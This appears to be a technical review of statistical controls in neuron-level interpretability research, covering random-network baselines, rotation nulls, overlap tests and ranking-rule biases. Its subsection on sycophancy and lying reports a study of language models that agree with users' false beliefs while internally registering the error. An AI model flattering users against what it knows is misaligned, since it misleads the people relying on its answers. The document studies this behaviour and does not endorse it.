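| Full reinitialisation | The architecture and the prompts | Everything the network learned |
| Random blocks | Also the trained token embeddings | What the attention and MLP blocks learned |
| One random block | All the other trained weights | What that block learned |
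| Random rotation of activations | The lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them | The link between information and single neurons |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and what the network learned early on | What it learned later |

Random weights also need a suitable scale, because each block adds its output to the embeddings in the residual stream. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings, draws the weights inside the blocks from a normal distribution and varies its standard deviation. The usual starting value in the models it studies is 0.02. A gated MLP multiplies the signal by three weight matrices, so halving all the weights cuts the output to roughly an eighth, while the trained embeddings keep their size. Small random weights therefore leave the embeddings almost unchanged, while large ones make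 the blocks' outputs dominate the residual stream.

Rotation works differently. Let $a$ be the list of activations in one layer and $Q$ a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without stretching them. Each entry of $Qa$ is a mixture of all the layer's neurons, but for any two prompts

$$(Qa)\cdot(Qa') = a \cdot a'$$

A linear classifier with no penalty, or with a penalty on the squared weights, does exactly as well on the rotated activations as on the original ones. An L1-penalised classifier depends on the choice of axes, because its penalty favours solutions that use few of them. Scores for single units also change under rotation. If the best rotated units score as high as the best real neurons, the layer carries the information but individual neurons have no special role in representing it.

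Whichever variant the researcher chooses, the ranking rule has to select neurons afresh in each randomised network. Unlike shuffling labels, this requires running every prompt again. After full reinitialisation, there is also no null distribution for a particular neuron, because neuron 500 in layer 10 of a random network shares only its position with its counterpart in the trained one. The comparison therefore has to use a summary, such as the highest score, the number of neurons above a cut-off or the effect of the selected set.

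### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, each time comparing the trained model with 100 randomised ones. The first set of probes used BERT's activations, averaged over the words in each of 1,000 sentences, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test did not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer.

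A random network can perform this well because it still gives each word a fairly consistent vector. The average vector for a sentence then reflects which words it contains, and the probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and a larger sample might have made that advantage significant.

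In the second test, one probe per layer was trained on 500 sentences to predict parts of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and it exceeded the random networks' accuracy only in those layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves. The paper therefore focuses on how much the trained model outperforms the random networks, rather than chance.

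In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The random networks kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning they explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Probes on the output of the random blocks reached about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers did better than this by about 25 standard deviations of the random results.

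That figure is a poor measure of the size of the improvement. All 100 random networks share the same embeddings, so their results vary little, and even a modest gain is many standard deviations. A trained network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45 and beat the random networks' 0.38 without computing anything about geography. Evidence that the blocks add spatial information therefore requires the final layer to beat the embeddings as well.

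*World Properties without World Models* (2026) separates the two sources more directly. It uses a linear map to predict a model's activations from static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, and then probes the predicted part and the remainder separately. One null control removes a random part of the activations with the same variance as the predicted part, to check whether any removal of that size would hurt the probe. Another repeats the procedure with the static vectors assigned to the wrong words, to check whether the fitting causes the effect.

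### Interpretable features without training

A random network can also yield units that seem to have a clear meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomised versions: the models before training, models with all weights redrawn, and models with all weights redrawn except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The redrawn weights matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

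For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of when the feature was active. It then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text were those on which the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random transformers were often similar, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Earlier work at Anthropic on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random versions.

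Part of the explanation may be that language is already sparse, since any particular concept appears in few sentences. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why random layers would preserve this. Suppose an input $x$ is a mixture of a few active concepts $z$, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

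After the network is randomised, the same few concepts are still active but have different directions, and a sparse autoencoder can search for those. In toy experiments, the outputs of random MLPs even looked sparser than their inputs.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders blamed the metric rather than the features. A feature that fires on a single word is the easiest kind to explain, so it scores well although it requires almost no computation. Heap and colleagues' own results support this. In trained models, feature activations were spread over more tokens in later layers, while in random models the features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation, but they do not conclude that trained models lack such features.

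If a researcher selects neurons and has a language model describe them, a good score for the descriptions means little until the researcher has repeated these steps on neurons from a random network and scored the results.

Later studies randomised the autoencoder instead of the transformer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left some of the autoencoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. These versions were only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones at predicting a property of the text from five features at a time. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) ran a similar check on its finding that fine-tuning on example answers leaves a consistent mark on a model's activations. The mark was 15.9 standard deviations from the null with a trained autoencoder and 16.4 with a random one. The paper therefore does not present the mark as evidence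 about the autoencoder's features. This problem does not arise for neurons, because they are part of the model and no second network has to find them.

### Counting language-selective neurons

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model trained mainly for Tamil, applied a random-network control to MLP neurons. It counted a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activated it most came from Tamil-script passages, which made up half of a 6,000-passage collection. In the Tamil model, 44% of active neurons were selective, compared with 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models and 2.5% in a random-weight version of the smallest of the three.

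The 2.5% is the rate at which the rule selects neurons without any learning. For Gemma, 54% of the tokens in the collection were in Tamil script. If each neuron's top 20 were drawn independently from the collection, about 1.5% of neurons would have 16 or more Tamil tokens, so the random network is not far above chance. As a rough estimate, if neurons in the trained Gemma qualified by accident as often as those in the random network, they would make up about 18% of the selected set (2.5/14), though the control does not show which neurons these are.

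The report randomised only a Gemma model, so there is no matching baseline for the Tamil model's 44%. The Tamil model has a different architecture and tokeniser. The gap is too large for the missing baseline to matter much to the claim that the Tamil model's neurons are selective, but the control cannot show that training mostly on Tamil caused the difference between 44% and 14%.

### Rotating the connections between neurons

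When the test statistic depends only on the weights, the null distribution may have an exact formula. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the output of each neuron in GPT-2 small lines up with the input of every neuron in a later layer. For an earlier neuron with output vector $w$ and a later one with input vector $r$, the coupling is

$$C = \frac{|r \cdot w|}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

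which is 1 if the vectors point along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which makes 66 × 3,072² = 622,854,144 such pairs.

The null model randomly rotates one of the two vectors, so that it is equally likely to point in any direction. In $d$ dimensions, the squared coupling $C^2$ then follows a Beta$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$ distribution with mean $1/d$. With GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a typical coupling is about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The table compares the number of pairs expected under this null with the number in the trained model.

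| Coupling above | Expected pairs | Observed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

The formula also gives the distribution of the highest coupling among all the pairs, as in a max-statistic test. If the pairs were independent, the maximum would exceed 0.231 only 5% of the time, but the highest observed value is 0.89. The connections with coupling above 0.5 also seem to be in use, since the activations of these pairs on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

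Most neuron pairs still have couplings close to what chance predicts, so the strong connections stand out. The same null is much less useful for attention heads. Wang calculated three kinds of coupling for each pair of heads. On average, 47% were at least two standard deviations above chance in GPT-2, compared with 2% to 3% in randomly initialised models. Beating the null therefore shows little more than that the model has been trained, and choosing connections this way would keep nearly half of them.

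To select connections, Wang compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind, separated by the same number of layers:

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. After correction for multiple tests, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads remained. This method assumes that most pairs in a group are unexceptional, so it would not work for connections from the token embeddings, which nearly every head reads.

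Neuron attribution can have the same problem. If most neurons in a trained network score higher than those in a random one, the random network is a poor baseline for selecting neurons in the trained network.

### A network without the behaviour

A random network is also difficult to use as a control for ablation and attribution scores, because these scores measure effects on an output and a random network does not perform the task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia models during training. After 512 steps, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and each chose the right verb for both sentences in fewer than 2% of pairs. By step 2,000, the ten versions of Pythia-410M had a median accuracy of 96.9%.

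Yao and colleagues measured how necessary a set of neurons is by the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears on ablation:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}$$

Here $G$ is the average difference in log probability between the right and the wrong verb. If a model ignores the subject and half the subjects are plural, its correct and incorrect preferences cancel out and $G$ is zero, so necessity is undefined. In a random network $G$ will be close to zero but not exactly zero, so necessity is defined but can be misleadingly large. If $G$ is 0.01 and ablation happens to change it by 0.02, the neurons appear to be 200% necessary.

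Measuring the drop in accuracy avoids the division but makes the control too easy to pass. A model with random weights would presumably score zero on mathematics problems before and after any ablation, so any set of neurons whose ablation lowers the trained model's accuracy would pass, even the large random sets in Ji and colleagues' study of keystone neurons. Comparison with the random network shows that training gave the model an ability it could lose. Showing that the selected neurons matter more than others still requires ablating random neurons in the trained model.

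One solution is to use a test statistic that doesn't depend on performing the task, such as the number of language-selective neurons or how well the selection repeats on new prompts. Another is to use a checkpoint that already performs the task. Pythia-1B was 99.0% accurate at agreement after 2,000 steps and 94.8% at the end of training, so both checkpoints have a clear preference that can be attributed to neurons.

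Comparing a trained network with an earlier checkpoint tests only what later training changed. Yao and colleagues counted how many top-ranked neurons they needed to control at least half of the model's preference. For Pythia-1B this took about 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of which were among the earlier 42. At step 50,000 it took 41, including 20 of the 21 from step 18,000. Because the count changes while accuracy stays high, a comparison with a single checkpoint could be misleading. But a researcher can follow individual neurons across checkpoints from the same training run, which is impossible with a freshly randomised network.

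### Several explanations that all pass

A selected set can pass every control described so far and still not be the only explanation of the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and regards it as a deeper problem than false positives. Its example has two units, $A$ and $B$, which both copy a yes-or-no property $X$ of the input. The model answers yes if either unit is on:

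$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

If a researcher switches off everything except $A$, the model still answers correctly, which suggests that $A$ is responsible. The same experiment with $B$ suggests that $B$ is. Both explanations fit perfectly and would beat a random network. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, since each consists of one unit. Ablating either unit alone has no effect, because the other is enough to produce the correct answer, so this test suggests that neither is responsible.

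More varied interventions can settle this case. If the researcher turns $A$ on when $X$ is no, the model answers yes, which rules out the explanation that only $B$ matters. Turning $B$ on rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters, which leaves the explanation that the model uses both. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant routes, and those routes may differ between prompts.

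Redundancy of this kind occurs in trained models. Wang studied how GPT-2 repeats a sequence from earlier in its prompt. Ablating the five attention heads already known to do this removed 60.8% of the ability. Ablating a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, although each of the other 25 had almost no effect when ablated alone. Random groups of 30 heads, matched by layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five heads therefore pass a random control easily even though they are only part of the mechanism.

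*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this kind of research assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. Neither assumption guarantees that only one such algorithm or part exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even among the smallest circuits that reproduced it. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well, instead of only the one their method happened to return.

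## Testing whether two sets of neurons overlap more than chance

Many studies select neurons for two tasks or two languages, count the neurons the two sets share, and conclude that the model uses shared mechanisms. For example, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the neurons selected for related languages overlap more than those selected for unrelated ones. To interpret such a count, a researcher needs to know how many neurons the two sets would share by chance.

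### The hypergeometric test

Suppose a model has $N$ neurons, and two tasks select $K_1$ and $K_2$ of them. If the second set were a random draw from all the neurons, the probability of exactly $x$ shared neurons would be

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K_1}{x}\binom{N-K_1}{K_2-x}}{\binom{N}{K_2}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose $x$ neurons from the first set and the rest from outside it. The denominator counts all the ways to choose $K_2$ neurons. Their ratio is the hypergeometric probability of an overlap of $x$, and the mean overlap is $K_1K_2/N$. The p-value is the probability that a random set of $K_2$ neurons shares at least as many neurons with the first set as the real second set does.

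Two random sets of 348 neurons from Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 share on average

$$\frac{348^2}{348{,}160} \approx 0.35$$

neurons. The probability of sharing two or more is about 0.048, and for three or more it is about 0.005. The test can therefore find a significant overlap between sets that have less than 1% of their neurons in common.

When two sets each contain a fraction $q$ of the network's neurons, the chance level for their Jaccard overlap is about $q/(2-q)$. For sets containing the top 0.1% of neurons, this is 0.05%.

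### Sets concentrated in the same layers

The hypergeometric test assumes that a random set could come from anywhere in the network, but ranking rules often favour certain layers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons each for refusal, capitals and subject-verb agreement in a 16-layer Llama model. For each task, 82% to 87% of the neurons were in the last three layers. Even if neurons were chosen at random within each layer, two sets with this distribution would share almost four times as many neurons as the hypergeometric formula predicts.

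Suppose two sets of 348 neurons in Gemma 3 4B both fall within the same five of its 34 layers. Those layers contain 51,200 neurons, so the expected overlap is about 2.4 neurons, compared with 0.35 if the sets were drawn from all layers. If the sets share five neurons, a test that samples uniformly from all layers gives a p-value of about 0.00003, whereas a test restricted to the five layers gives about 0.09.

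A layer-stratified null corrects for this by keeping the number of neurons that each task selects in each layer. If layer $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ neurons, of which the two tasks select $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

To get the whole null distribution, the researcher randomly reassigns one task's selections among the neurons of each layer, counts the shared neurons, and repeats this thousands of times. A significant result means that the tasks share particular neurons, beyond using the same layers.

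### Sycophancy and lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) applied this null to attention heads. Pandey tested whether models that agree with a user's false belief (sycophancy) internally register the error. One set of prompts gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" Another set, based on different facts, asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey calls the second task factual lying, although the model only judges the statements. For each task, Pandey scored every head by how much its average output differed between right and wrong answers.

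Pandey kept the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task, so that two random sets would share about one head. Across twelve models, the real sets shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey also shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times in eight models, and the real overlap remained significant in all eight (p < 0.0001).

This result rules out layer concentration as the whole explanation, but the reported effect sizes, 10 to 56 times chance, are still relative to drawing heads uniformly from the whole model. In Gemma-2-2B, the tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, which is 12 times chance by that measure. If both top-15 sets came from the same five layers, which contain 40 heads, the expected overlap would be 5.6 heads. An overlap of 13 would still be highly significant, but only about 2.3 times chance.

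Ratios to chance are also hard to compare between models. With this cut-off, even identical sets reach a ratio of only about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 14 for Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads and 71 for Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120. Llama's ratio of 56 therefore means that its sets share a slightly smaller fraction of their heads than Gemma's, which have a ratio of 12. The ratios grow even faster with three tasks. When Pandey added a task about agreeing with opinions, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B was 51 times chance but consisted of four heads.

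A few components with very large outputs can create an overlap, as in Gemma-3-27B. Its two sets shared 8 of 15 heads, about 70 times the overlap expected if heads were drawn uniformly at random, but the top heads' outputs for the two tasks were nearly orthogonal (average cosine similarity 0.06). Heads in the first layer had outputs about 100 times larger than those elsewhere, so they dominated both rankings. If all 15 heads in each set came from that layer's 32 heads, chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven. Pandey excluded this model from the analysis of individual heads.

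Comparisons with other tasks give a more realistic baseline than random heads. Unrelated sentiment and topic tasks produced overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance. In Gemma-2-2B, a factual task that required judging correctness shared 13 of 15 heads with sycophancy, but only 5 when the task no longer required that judgement. Repeating the selection for the same task on a second dataset gives a realistic upper limit. In Llama-3.3-70B, repeating the sycophancy selection on a second trivia dataset reproduced 61 of 72 heads, and sycophancy and lying shared nearly as many, 51.

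Shared heads may do different things in each task. The opinion task used many of the same heads, but its direction in the residual stream was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors. A neuron is more constrained because its output vector is fixed, although different inputs may activate it for different reasons. Overlap also doesn't show that the shared components are necessary. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. But in Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their mean had no more effect than doing the same to random heads.

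### Modular organisation across 46 tasks

In the modularity study described earlier, Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Even 3.0% is about 60 times the overlap expected under uniform chance. In the smallest of the six models, it means that two tasks share about 76 of their 1,311 neurons, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. A hypergeometric test would therefore show significant sharing between typical tasks from different domains, the opposite of the separation Han and colleagues set out to show.

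This background overlap is more likely to come from neurons that help produce an answer whatever the task than from layer concentration. Layer concentration can explain little of it, because the selected neurons would all have to fall within one or two layers to overlap this much by chance, and Han and colleagues found them across the middle and later layers.

The evidence for modularity is the contrast between the average overlap within domains (12.9%) and across domains (3.0%). When Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels, the expected value of both averages was about 5.8%. Shuffling the labels preserves general reuse of neurons, so that reuse cannot explain the contrast. The test also requires no assumptions about layers or about neurons being independent. The contrast was significant in each of the six models, with overlaps of 11.1% to 14.2% within domains and 2.3% to 3.5% across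 them. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps also largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The domains differ considerably. The accuracy columns below show the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks other than the one used for selection.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
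|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, so it strongly influences the overall within-domain drop of 25.9 points. If each domain counted equally, the drop would be about 19 points. Overlap was significantly higher within each domain than outside it, but the difference in ablation effects was not significant for social reasoning (p = 0.074 for the comparison in the table).

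The shuffle also treats the 46 tasks as exchangeable, although some are close variants. Eight of the formal tasks involve addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, with two or three numbers written as digits or words. Shuffling the labels usually separates these variants, which the real domain labels keep together. A stricter test would move each family of similar tasks as a block, which would leave far fewer independent units.

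#### Thresholds and replacement values

Han and colleagues repeated both analyses with different cut-offs. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the ablation results come from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected | Uniform chance overlap | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy drop within domains | Accuracy drop across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
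| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was significant at every cut-off, so it does not depend on the choice of 0.1%. But the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4 as the sets grew. The separation between domains is therefore strongest among the highest-ranked neurons, and wider sets contain many neurons that tasks from different domains share.

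The size of the ablation effect depends on the replacement value. Activations from the alternative prompt, which the main experiments used, can push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, they lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while the neurons' mean activations lowered it by 8.0 and zeros by 6.2. All three methods did more damage within domains than across them.

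#### A model that cannot do the tasks

Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with GPT-2 small to check whether the prompts and the pipeline could create the pattern on their own. The model answered both prompts correctly in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of pairs in the reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both prompts.

In GPT-2, the within-domain overlap was 2.7 times the cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05). The prompts and pipeline alone therefore do not produce the full pattern in every network. However, GPT-2's attribution scores are hard to interpret on tasks where it barely distinguishes the two prompts, so its weak separation could reflect noisy scores. The selected sets are also tiny, at about 37 neurons each (0.1%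 of the model's neurons).

### Shared words, templates and active neurons

To test whether shared vocabulary and meaning explain the contrast, Han and colleagues calculated the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{overlap} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{same domain} + \gamma \cdot \text{prompt similarity} + \text{error}$$

in which "same domain" is 1 or 0 and the other two variables are standardised. If prompt similarity explained the whole pattern, $\beta$ would be near zero. It was 0.38 after controlling for shared words, 0.47 with static word vectors and 0.42 with Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings. With SBERT, a network trained to represent the meaning of sentences, it fell to 0.14. All four values were significant, so domain still predicted overlap. But the much lower value with SBERT suggests that meaning accounts for part of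 the effect, and a better measure of meaning might account for more.

Shared prompt templates could also explain the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use a template with two worked examples followed by a new case, so 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks have the same format. Attribution patching excludes neurons that respond equally to the original and alternative prompts, but some neurons may specialise in choosing between two labels in this format. Three social tasks also use two worked examples. If format matters, their neurons should overlap with those of the physical tasks more than the neurons of other social tasks do. Rewriting the same tasks in several templates would test this more directly.

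Vocabulary and script can also explain overlap between languages' units. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) selected language-linked units using ordinary text, then again after shuffling the words, which removes most of the grammar. The two selections overlapped strongly. Shared units between related languages may therefore reflect similar words or writing systems rather than shared grammatical processing.

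Some neurons are active on most inputs. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons in a layer for prompts on different subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects had high overlap. In layers 15 and 25, high overlap occurred mainly between similar subjects, and by layer 35 the overall overlap had risen again. Ranking neurons by activity alone could therefore show extensive overlap between any two subjects, especially in early and late layers.

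One remedy is to subtract each neuron's usual activity before ranking. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* did this when it compared neurons selected for a label such as "angry" using speech with those selected using written descriptions. For each label, it subtracted a neuron's average activation for the other labels from its average for that label. A hypergeometric test of the overlap gave p-values below $10^{-29}$ for every label.

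A second test permuted the label pairings to check whether matching labels, such as angry speech and "angry" text, shared more neurons than mismatched ones. Matching labels shared significantly more neurons in all nine combinations of model and task that the study could test. The other three combinations concerned speaker gender, which had only two labels and therefore only two possible pairings, so the p-value could not fall below 0.5, however large the overlap.

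### Matching neurons between models

Jaccard overlap can compare a model with its fine-tuned version, because each neuron keeps its position. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* found that on average only 14% of the 200 neurons selected for a task in Llama-3.2-1B were also selected in its instruction-tuned version, and concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. A low overlap needs a control too, because noisy selection can lower the overlap even if the model has not changed. Selecting neurons twice in the same model, with a different half of the prompts each time, would show how much overlap to expect without fine-tuning.

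Neurons in separately trained models have no common numbering, so researchers have to match them by activity. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. The best of tens of thousands of correlations can be high by chance, or because two layers contain similar information in different arrangements.

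Their null model approximately rotated the activations of each layer in the other model, which replaces single neurons with random mixtures but keeps the responses aligned with the same text. For neuron $i$, they then calculated the excess correlation

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. Both terms use a maximum, so the null repeats the search for the best match. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified.

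They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. The measure can also miss neurons with close counterparts. For example, a neuron that has a correlation of 0.9 with a neuron in another model and 0.5 with the best mixture has an excess of only 0.4. The null tests whether individual neurons correspond better than mixtures do, which is a stricter requirement than similarity between models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later used the same baseline to follow universal neurons through training.

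In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a different matching rule to study "Rosetta neurons", which have similar activation patterns in separately trained models. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's most strongly correlated partner. The number of pairs increased with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons.

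Mutual best matches occur even without real similarity, because the rule requires no minimum correlation. If two models had $N$ neurons each and all the correlations were independent random numbers, a given pair would be a mutual match with probability $1/(2N-1)$. There are $N^2$ pairs, so about half the neurons in each model would be matched by chance. Real correlations are far from independent, so the null has to be computed from the activations.

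Dravid and colleagues randomly reordered the text positions for one model before calculating the correlations. This input-permutation null keeps each neuron's distribution of activations but pairs the activations with the wrong inputs. It produced only about 20 to 100 matches, and the number did not increase systematically with model size. By comparison, two separately trained Pythia-410M models had 5,178 matches among 98,304 neurons.

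The result is strong evidence that matched neurons respond to the same inputs, but those inputs may be as simple as a punctuation mark. Shuffling individual positions also breaks up runs of related text, so moving whole passages would be a stricter control. Comparison with this null also doesn't show that single neurons are special, because random mixtures of neurons in two similar models would respond to the same text too. Testing whether single neurons are special requires a rotated baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues used.

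## Results produced by the ranking rule

A finding about a set of neurons can hold up on fresh prompts and still reflect only what the ranking rule favoured. Most rules favour some properties unrelated to the behaviour, such as a large activation, a particular response shape or a position in certain layers. These properties persist on held-out prompts, unlike the winner's curse, which disappears because it comes from noise. A neuron that is very active on one set of prompts will usually be very active on the next, so if a rule favours active neurons, the finding that the neurons it selects for some behaviour are unusually active will usually replicate.

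Suppose the score of neuron $i$ has three independent parts:

$$s_i = b_i + e_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Suppose a neuron's score is $b_i + e_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $b_i$ is the part the ranking rule produces regardless of the behaviour, $e_i$ is the neuron's real relation to the behaviour, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If these terms are independent and have variances 9, 1 and 1, scores from two separate sets of prompts have a correlation of 10/11, or 0.91, because they share $b_i$ and $e_i$. Their correlation with $e_i$ is only $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30. Without $b_i$, the correlation between the two sets of scores would fall to 0.50 and the correlation with $e_i$ would rise to 0.71, so $b_i$ makes the ranking more repeatable but less informative about the behaviour.

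### The shape of number neurons

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) re-examined four claimed parallels between language models and brains. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the parallels depended on how they ranked neurons.

Some neurons in brains that respond to numbers have a bell-shaped response, which peaks at a preferred number and falls off on either side. Wu and colleagues gave each model the prompt "The number is *n*" for every number from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with *n*, the responses of all the selected neurons in every model rose or fell steadily, and none was bell-shaped.

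Ranking by linear correlation strongly favours neurons whose activation changes steadily with $n$ over bell-shaped ones. If a neuron's activation follows the curve $-(n-v)^2$, which peaks at $v$, its correlation with $n$ is zero for a peak at 20.5, 0.66 for a peak at 25 and 0.88 for a peak at 30. Wu and colleagues called a neuron bell-shaped only if a quadratic curve explained over 15 percentage points more of its variance than a straight line. A bell-shaped neuron's correlation must therefore be below $\sqrt{0.85}$, or about 0.92. In a model with enough steady neurons above 0.92, no bell-shaped neuron can reach the top of the ranking. Wu and colleagues say the rule excludes bell-shaped neurons by construction. That is slightly too strong, because in one model the best neuron's correlation on held-out numbers was only 0.68.

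Neither fresh data nor shuffled labels would reveal that the ranking rule favors steady neurons. The selected neurons also respond steadily to held-out numbers. Neurons selected using shuffled labels would have no consistent slope on the held-out numbers, so the slope of the real set would be highly significant by comparison. This would be good evidence that the selected neurons track number, but not that number neurons in general respond steadily.

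Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activation on held-out numbers. Under this rule, 0% to 43% of each model's top 30 neurons were bell-shaped, with the highest share in Llama-3.1-70B. Five of the seven Qwen models had none in the top 30, but every model had bell-shaped neurons further down the ranking.

The quadratic rule introduces its own bias by favoring broad curves. A quadratic curve explains only about 3% of the variance of a neuron that fires only on 17, even though no neuron could be more specific to a number. The range of 0% to 43% is therefore not an estimate of how common bell-shaped number neurons are.

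Wu and colleagues also tested whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to the number or only to its digits, by comparing their responses to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two response curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70. Random neurons in the same models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so only the excess over random neurons is evidence that the selected neurons represent number in a special way.

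### Localising Chinese and English

The other parallel was that different neurons support different languages. Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by activation times gradient on 32 sentences in each language. This score is attribution patching with the alternative activation set to zero. They ablated the top neurons and measured the model's prediction error on 12 held-out sentences. Ablating the Chinese neurons raised the error significantly more on Chinese than on English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons raised it significantly more on English than on Chinese in only five.

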